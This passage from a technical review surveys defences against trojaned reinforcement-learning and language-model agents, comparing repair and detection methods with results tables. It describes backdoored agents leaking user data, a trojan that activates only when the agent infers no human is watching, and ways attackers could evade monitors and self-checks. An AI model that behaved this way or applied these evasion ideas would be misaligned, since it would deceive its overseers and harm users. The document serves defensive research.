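\max_{\phi}\ J(\pi_\phi,\Delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi(s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(s)\big)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ in clean states}
$$

J(π_φ, Δ) is the true return with the restored trigger Δ present. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones. If the old policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, changing them to 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 gives a divergence of 0.08, while moving the 0.98 to a different action gives 4.4.

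The limit applies only in clean states, where the trojaned agent already behaves well and can serve as its own teacher, so its behavior in triggered states can still change freely. The defender could limit the change in clean return directly, but estimating that return for every new version of the policy would take many episodes, while estimating the divergence takes only a sample of clean states.

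The table compares clean training with *BIRD*'s repair. The first three result columns give performance under the attacker's real trigger, and the last gives the repaired agent's clean performance as a share of its performance before the repair.

| Scenario | Unrepaired | Clean training | *BIRD* | Clean performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 8.0 | 10.6 | 269 | 107% |
| Space Invaders | 19 | 21 | 543 | 87% |
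| Qbert | 150 | 173 | 12,694 | 99% |
| Seaquest | 146 | 159 | 1,686 | 101% |
| StarCraft team, QMIX | 6.5% | 6.7% | 70.9% | 94% |
| StarCraft team, COMA | 1.3% | 5.3% | 90.7% | 96% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 16.5% | 18.4% | 46.7% | 91% |
| Sumo | 11.2% | 12.5% | 25.1% | 94% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 22.5% | 21.5% | 43.1% | 89% |

With the trigger present, the repaired agents regained 87 to 98 per cent of the original clean performance. The repair worked in You Shall Not Pass even though *BIRD*'s detector was unreliable there, so a restored trigger may be accurate enough to repair a policy but not to establish that the policy has a trojan.

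Chen and colleagues also retrained agents without resetting any neurons, which worked much less well. Under the real trigger, the COMA team won 6.7 per cent of games, compared with 90.7 per cent with resetting, and the agent in You Shall Not Pass won 29.5 per cent, compared with 46.7. A further control, resetting the same number of randomly chosen neurons, would test whether the restored trigger picks out the right ones.

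An attacker who expects this repair can try to avoid creating very active neurons. Chen and colleagues simulated this in Space Invaders by penalising large weights while they planted the trojan. The repair raised the score under the trigger from 170 to 512 and reduced the clean score only from 582 to 563. Even before the repair, this trojan was weaker than the standard one, which lowered the score to 19. The experiment did not test a trojan spread over hundreds of neurons or placed in neurons the agent needs for ordinary play.

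Chen and colleagues reran *BIRD* for *Plan2Cleanse* using about 30,000 environment steps for Pong and 50,000 for Breakout, each less than a thousandth of the 80 million training states in *TrojDRL*. A buyer who could not train a replacement could therefore still run this repair, although it lowered the Breakout agent's clean score by 13 per cent.

### Correcting the actions that follow a trigger

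PolicyCleanse repairs agents with opponent-action triggers. Its search has already produced many opponent sequences that make the agent fail, and the defender records the resulting episodes. For each harmful action in these recordings, the defender returns the simulator to the same state and looks for a better one:

$$
\hat a_n=\arg\max_{a_n}\ \sum_{t=n}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_t
$$

If a humanoid starts to fall at step 12, for example, the defender tries other actions from step 12 onwards and keeps those that lead to the highest return. Guo and colleagues find these actions with a policy-gradient algorithm, but a defender who has a clean agent can instead use the action that agent chooses in each state.

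The agent then learns to imitate a mixture of corrected and ordinary episodes. The ordinary episodes preserve its normal play, and the corrected ones teach it to act normally when the trigger appears, which clean training does not. The defender also trains the agent on many candidate triggers, which should make it less likely to learn an exception for one inaccurate copy of the trigger.

Guo and colleagues varied the number of triggers in the training data for one randomly chosen trojaned agent per game. They used 10,000 ordinary episodes for the ants' race and 100,000 for the other games. About 1,500 triggers were enough in the humanoid games, but more than 1,000 made the result worse in the ants' race. The repair took close to two hours per agent.

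In every game, their repaired agents won more often than agents fine-tuned on the same amount of data, by at least 3 per cent. The advantage was small in the closest game, but both methods greatly improved on the unrepaired agent in two games.

The benefit was smaller when Chen and colleagues reran the repair for *Plan2Cleanse*. The humanoid regained about two-fifths of the win rate it had lost to the trigger, but this gain of five percentage points could be due to chance.

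This rerun trained the agent on 50,000 state-action pairs, to match the amount of computation used by the other methods. The original experiments used up to 100,000 whole episodes, each containing many pairs. The rerun therefore doesn't show how well PolicyCleanse works with as much training as it had in the original experiments, only how well it works with little training.

### SHINE's retraining and its guarantee

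*SHINE* repairs the agent in the environment where the attacker may still be showing the trigger. The defender uses the restored trigger to sort states into triggered and clean ones, then retrains the policy to increase its return in this environment, while separately limiting how much the policy can change overall and how much it can change in clean states.

Yuan and colleagues compared this with direct retraining, which continues training in the same environment without using a restored trigger. The table gives scores for the Atari games and win percentages for the rest. "Attacked" means the trigger appears at random during the episode.

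| Scenario | Attacked, before | Attacked, direct | Attacked, *SHINE* | Clean, before | Clean, direct | Clean, *SHINE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Breakout | 16.4 | 20.4 | 28.6 | 22.3 | 21.8 | 25.4 |
| Space Invaders | 108 | 639 | 833 | 685 | 723 | 835 |
| StarCraft team, QMIX | 19.6 | 82.6 | 99.1 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 99.2 |
| StarCraft team, COMA | 62.0 | 88.9 | 92.3 | 96.3 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
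| You Shall Not Pass | 17.9 | 27.8 | 48.2 | 49.8 | 38.4 | 49.5 |
| Sumo | 10.4 | 23.6 | 32.4 | 29.3 | 23.5 | 33.5 |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 16.2 | 37.6 | 52.4 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 52.9 |

Direct retraining helped much more than training in a clean environment did in *BIRD*, because the agent sometimes encounters the real trigger and loses reward by responding to it. But it barely helped in Pong under attack, and it sharply reduced clean performance in three of the eight scenarios. *SHINE* did better under attack in all eight. Some of its gains probably come from ordinary extra training, since the clean Space Invaders score also rose from 685 to 835.

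Retraining with a wrong trigger can do more harm than using no trigger. When Yuan and colleagues used the same retraining with triggers from Neural Cleanse, the clean score fell from 22.3 to 12.7 in Breakout and from 685 to 302 in Space Invaders.

Yuan and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee in two parts: the retrained agent should do at least as well as the trojaned one under attack, and its clean return should change by only a limited amount. The first part does not guarantee that the trojan is removed, since a repair that raised the win rate under attack from 10 to 11 per cent would satisfy it.

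The second part rests on the inequality

$$
|J(\pi,E)-J(\hat\pi,E)|\le C\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)
$$

which *BIRD* also uses, with the two policies in the opposite order. It cannot hold in general if C is a fixed constant. Take a one-step task with two actions, one worth 1 and the other 0, and a policy that chooses each half the time. Raising the probability of the better action to 0.51 changes the return by 0.01 and gives a divergence of 0.0002, so C has to be at least 50. Raising it to only 0.501 changes the return by 0.001 and gives a divergence of 0.000002, so C has to be at least 500. Smaller changes require an ever larger C.

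A similar inequality with a square root does hold. If rewards lie between 0 and 1,

$$
|J(\pi,E)-J(\hat\pi,E)|\le\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}}{2}}
$$

where the bar denotes the average over the clean states that the original policy visits, with later visits discounted. This version also fits the retraining better, because *SHINE* limits the average divergence rather than the maximum.

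The basic idea therefore still holds, but the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. To guarantee that the clean return changes by no more than 5, the defender would have to keep the average divergence below 0.0000005. The evidence that *SHINE* preserves normal play comes from its experiments.

The guarantee also depends on sorting states correctly. If the restored trigger is inaccurate, the defender may mistake triggered states for clean ones, and the limit on clean states will then help preserve the planted behaviour. Yuan and colleagues assume a single trojan and, for pixel triggers, a fixed shape and position. The trigger also has to appear during retraining.

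Chen and colleagues could not reproduce *SHINE*'s Atari results for *Plan2Cleanse*. They give no scores for their attempt, so it is unclear how far short it fell or whether the trigger restoration or the retraining was at fault. Vyas and colleagues had more success with *SHINE*. Given these mixed results, a buyer should test the method on an agent they have trojaned themselves before relying on it.

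### Pruning and forced forgetting

Some repairs for classifiers can be done without knowing the trigger. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean inputs, then trains the remaining network on clean data. It relies on the trojan using neurons that otherwise do little. Removing these neurons can disable the trojan, even though clean training alone would leave them unchanged.

Pruning often gives poor results on image classifiers. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) reports that pruning removed an active trojan only when it also substantially reduced normal accuracy. In a TrojAI test on traffic-sign classifiers, simple weight pruning had a fidelity of 0.52. After pruning, the attack still worked on 24 per cent of triggered images, and clean models were only 51 per cent accurate.

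*BIRD* leaves the pruning of policies to future work. The trojan that Vyas and colleagues insert by editing weights would be a good test, since *BIRD* and *SHINE* both failed against it. They prove that on clean inputs, the agent with this trojan earns the same expected return as the original policy would without the altered neurons. Removing exactly those neurons should therefore disable the trojan without lowering the agent's clean return any further.

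The right neurons to prune are hard to identify because a clean policy may also have neurons that are active only in rare situations, such as an emergency stop. If those situations do not occur in the defender's clean episodes, pruning could remove a skill the agent needs, and testing on those episodes would not reveal the loss.

A more drastic method is to make the network forget everything. Reese and colleagues describe SEAM, which first trains a classifier on clean images with random labels, so that the classifier loses both its normal ability and the trojan. SEAM then restores the normal ability by training on a small set of correctly labelled images. For a policy, the suspect agent's own actions in clean episodes could serve as the correct labels. However, an agent that relearns from a small set of episodes may make mistakes that lead it into unfamiliar states, where it has no examples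 to imitate.

### Trojans that return after retraining

Retraining from scratch discards every suspect weight, but Vyas and colleagues showed that it can still fail if the trojan comes from a software component used in training. The component tampers with the training process, so every agent trained with it acquires the trojan, whatever the network's design or starting weights. The finished policy runs without the component, and inspecting the policy will not show where the trojan came from.

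In six Atari games, agents trained with such a component kept 76 to 100 per cent of normal clean performance and lost 41 to 100 per cent of their return when the trigger appeared. Vyas and colleagues conclude that the attack defeats every defence based on retraining, but this follows only if the defender reuses the compromised component. The team tested *BIRD* and *SHINE* only against their other attack, which edits weights. The usual repairs might well work if the defender uses trustworthy training software.

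A defender should not repair a policy with the supplier's training code. An independent implementation is safer, although popular libraries can be compromised too. Vyas and colleagues recommend checking the integrity of the software and keeping records of where each model came from. The defender should also check that the file they deploy is the repaired one, since an attacker can add a trojan to a finished policy without retraining it.

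### The TrojAI programme's verdict

Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a trojan completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem. The methods they studied can reduce the threat, but defenders cannot be sure that a repaired model is clean.

The programme's repair competitions covered image classifiers and language models, not reinforcement-learning agents, so this verdict does not come from direct tests on policies. One of the best results on image classifiers left the weights unchanged and used a second network to correct the classifier's internal activations. Its fidelity was 0.94 or 0.97 (the report gives both figures). The second network was trained on 288 reference classifiers, half of them trojaned, and few buyers of a policy could assemble a comparable set.

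Reese and colleagues note that many repairs rely on rules of thumb that an attacker can evade. They call for methods with mathematical guarantees, such as adding random noise during training to limit the effect of a trigger. In the meantime, they advise organisations to combine checks on a model's origin with filtering and continuous monitoring during use.

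## Whether the methods carry over to language-model agents

Most of the defences described so far come from work on games, simulated robots and network controllers. Many newer agents instead use a large language model, a network that reads text and predicts what comes next. These agents browse websites, write code or serve customers. Attackers can plant trojans in them too, but several assumptions behind the earlier defences do not hold for language-model agents.

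### A language model as a policy

A language-model agent receives a request, writes text, calls a tool such as a browser or a database, reads the result and continues until it finishes the task. Its observation is all the text in its context, and its action is the next message or tool call. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defines a trojaned language-model agent by the same two-part rule as before, with a normal policy and a triggered one. The observation usually includes the earlier steps of the task, so a trigger that arrives in one tool result can remain there for many steps.

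Developers often train these agents to copy recordings of a stronger "teacher" agent carrying out tasks. Boisvert and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant a trojan by supplying recordings, supplying the base model, or controlling a web page or tool that the teacher uses. Because of this last route, even a developer who makes all the recordings in-house can end up with a trojaned agent. A small number of poisoned recordings made an agent leak confidential user data more than 80 per cent of the time when the trigger appeared.

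Language models have far more possible triggers than the earlier example of ten opponent moves, which had about a million possible sequences. A language model's vocabulary often has more than 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which gives at least 3 × 10²² possible sequences of five tokens. The trigger also need not be a single sequence. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that an attacker can scatter short strings across a conversation, and *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies attacks whose parts arrive through different tools and agents.

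Reese and colleagues describe a trojan that activates when the agent infers that no human is watching. The agent draws this conclusion from various clues, so there is no fixed trigger pattern to reconstruct. The trojan may also stay dormant during testing if the agent recognises that it is being observed. Reese and colleagues argue that attackers of agents aim to control the whole decision process rather than one output, and that defenders will have to monitor an agent's internal state, settings and interactions continuously.

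Some attacks that researchers call backdoors leave the network's weights unchanged. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks that enter through an agent's planning, memory or tools, including on commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot edit. On GPT models, memory attacks succeeded 78 per cent of the time on average, tool attacks 60 per cent and planning attacks 44 per cent. Inspecting the weights cannot reveal an attack that leaves them unchanged, so a buyer also has to check the agent's stored memory and tools.

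### Missing values, rewards and simulators

*BIRD* looks for the trigger in a value network that has learned from the attacker's inflated rewards. An agent trained only by imitation has neither rewards nor a value network. Some developers add reinforcement learning afterwards, but GRPO, a common algorithm, compares several attempts at the same task instead of using a value network. The inflated values that *BIRD* relies on are therefore rarely available. Boisvert and colleagues found that GRPO training improved ordinary performance but did not remove the trojan.

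PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse need a simulator and a measure of harm. Research benchmarks provide a simulator and a score for each task. Boisvert and colleagues used τ-Bench, in which the agent serves simulated shop or airline customers, and 165 web tasks from WebArena. But someone who buys an agent may use it with real email accounts and payments, which nobody can reset after a failed trial.

These searches also assume that inputs close to the trigger have some effect, and that assumption does carry over to language models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested trojaned language models on random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, a single token activated the trojan about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger. An attacker could also train a model to ignore incomplete triggers.

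### Attacks that leave the task intact

A trojaned language-model agent can serve the attacker and still complete the user's task. The table shows four results from Feng and colleagues as percentages. Accuracy is the share of tasks that passed an automatic check.

| Agent and model | Attack through | Attack success | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Planning | 97.4 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
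| Code, Qwen2.5-72B | Memory | 88.3 | 78.5 | 75.9 |
| Questions, Kimi K2 | Memory | 79.8 | 71.3 | 56.4 |
| Driving, GPT-5 mini | Tools | 92.5 | 57.5 | 40.5 |

In the web task, the attacker wants the agent to do things like buy the wrong item. At least 95 per cent of the attacked runs achieved the attacker's aim and still passed the check, so the check did not measure the harm. The driving agent's accuracy fell by 17 points. Feng and colleagues explain that each bad driving decision changes the next situation, so errors accumulate, as they do for the agents in earlier sections.

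Feng and colleagues cite the Kimi K2 result as a case where accuracy rose under attack, to 73.8 per cent, but their results table gives that figure for a different attack and shows a 15-point drop for this one. A defender can therefore see performance collapse in some cases, but can't rely on it happening.

A defender could look for particular harms instead, such as data leaving the system, but the same action can be harmful in one task and routine in another. Boisvert and colleagues report that existing defences either let the attack through or raise too many false alarms to be practical. They tested four guardrail models, which screen an agent's activity for unsafe content, and none stopped the leaks.

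### Reference models and the TrojAI language-model round

A TrojAI round in October 2024 tested whether detectors could learn from reference models at this scale. NIST published a training set of language models fine-tuned to follow instructions, some of them trojaned. According to Reese and colleagues, the submitted detectors stayed below an AUC of 0.6, while the best detectors for the programme's small agents were close to 1. Their cross-entropy was above 1.0, worse than the 0.69 that guessing would give. The analysts did not study the round further.

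Reese and colleagues say that the statistical traces of a trojan become insignificant in very large networks, and that there are too many possible texts for a conventional search for the trigger to be feasible. Large reference models are also expensive to produce. NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, the dataset for a companion round on repairs, has only two training models and 21 test models.

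The round tested language models on their own rather than agents, but Boisvert and colleagues got a similar result with agents. They fine-tuned trojaned base models on clean recordings. The trojans survived, and a detector that inspects weights failed to catch them.

### Newer ways to find a trigger in text

Newer detectors have done much better than those in the TrojAI round, but on different models. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues takes advantage of something a game-playing policy cannot do, which is to reproduce its training data. The defender gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Trojaned models often repeat poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The defender extracts the fragments that recur and scores each candidate x by

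$$
L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]
$$

where P is a set of ordinary prompts and γ, δ and ζ are weights. The first term is low if the model pays little attention to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. The second is low if the candidate makes the output more predictable, and the third is low if it makes the model's usual response unlikely. The defender then tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

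The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a trojan that produces a fixed sentence and five of six with a trojan that inserts security flaws into code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the method needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour holds for the search, but the final test for the code trojans counted security flaws, so the defender has to choose which kind of harm to measure.

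They used models that they had trojaned themselves or downloaded from a public site, not the ones from the TrojAI round, so their result doesn't replace the score of 0.6. They also concentrated on fixed phrases and did not test agents. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a trojan that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the trojan. The experiment used a single sampling setting, so it tested the scanner's main premise rather than the whole scanner.

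Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the harmful action and wants to find the circumstances that cause it. Their methods recovered meaning-based triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic models. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

A defender may be able to detect when a trojan activates without knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests in which simple classifiers detected imminent misbehaviour from a model's internal activations, with an AUC above 0.99. Those tests used models built for research, and an attacker who knows the classifier might be able to train a trojan that evades it.

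### A normal range for each model

Several runtime alarms learn an agent's normal behavior and flag departures from it. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, tested a related idea on 1,198 recorded runs of agents built on six language models. Half the runs were under attack. The detector used 51 measurements of each run, such as the time per step, the order of tool calls and the amount of data in and out.

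Detectors trained on one model were right 92.7 per cent of the time on that model and 49.2 per cent on the others, which is no better than guessing. The timing measurements varied most between models. Training one detector on all six models, with the model's identity as an input, raised accuracy to 90.6 per cent. A buyer who switched to a seventh model would probably need new recordings, including examples of attacks. Sanna simulated the attacks with altered prompts and tools and excluded trojans in the weights, so these figures don't show how well the detector would recognise a trojaned network.

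Detectors designed for single outputs have done poorly on agents. Feng and colleagues found that one that looks for unusual token probabilities was only modestly better than guessing. They suggest that ordinary reasoning and tool results dilute the signal over many steps. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (2024) reports very high false alarm rates for a detector designed for text classifiers, and points out that the defender doesn't know at which step the attack will come.

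### Checking reasoning against actions

Language-model agents often write down their reasoning before they act, which gives a defender evidence that a game-playing policy does not provide. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses this evidence in a defence called ReAgent. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the word "error" in a file, and the agent also deletes other files. ReAgent checks at each step whether the action matches the stated thought. When the task is finished, the model reconstructs the user's request from the thoughts alone, and ReAgent compares the reconstruction with the real request.

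The two checks cover different trojans. If the attacker plants the deletion only in the agent's actions, those actions will contradict its thoughts. If the thoughts mention the deletion too, the reconstructed request will include a deletion the user never asked for.

Li and colleagues tested agents that manage files, edit databases and shop online. Each cell in the table gives the share of attacks that got past ReAgent, followed by the false alarm rate.

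| Task | Trojan affects | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Thoughts and actions | 24% / 5% | 30% / 4% | 28% / 4% |
| Files | Actions only | 44% / 5% | 47% / 6% | 24% / 3% |
| Database | Thoughts and actions | 4% / 8% | 6% / 7% | 10% / 6% |
| Database | Actions only | 2% / 10% | 14% / 5% | 33% / 8% |
| Shopping | Thoughts and actions | 12% / 17% | 16% / 24% | 37% / 16% |
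| Shopping | Actions only | 10% / 12% | 21% / 17% | 48% / 22% |

ReAgent did far better than the alternatives. One alternative was to have the agent rephrase the user's request before acting on it, but at least 97 per cent of attacks in the database task still succeeded. However, ReAgent's false alarms would be a burden in use. If it caught 96 per cent of triggered tasks and flagged 8 per cent of clean ones, and one task in 100 contained the trigger, only about one alarm in nine would be real.

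These agents are also weak by current standards, and the file-management agents completed at most a third of their tasks. With the stronger GPT-4o, 12 per cent of attacks on the file task got through, and the false alarm rate was 6 per cent.

The second check was the more effective one against trojans that affect both thoughts and actions, but it runs too late to prevent damage, after the agent has deleted the database rows. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that ReAgent struggles when the planted action fits the request. If a user asks for sneakers and the trojan always picks one brand, nothing in the request rules out that choice.

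By default, the suspect model checks itself. Li and colleagues assume that a trojan leaves the model's analytical ability intact, but an attacker could train the model to approve the planted actions. The design allows a separate model to make the comparisons instead, which would make this evasion harder.

### Attempts at repair

Clean training has worked as badly on language-model agents as on game-playing ones. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a trojaned database agent on 3,000 ordinary chat examples, and after three passes through the data the attack still succeeded 93 per cent of the time. This was a weak test because chat examples contain few database tasks, but Boisvert and colleagues' trojans also survived clean training on agent tasks. Pruning the 20 per cent of weights closest to zero left attack success rates between 69 and 99 per cent. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026)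 describes defences designed for trojaned language-model agents as still scarce.
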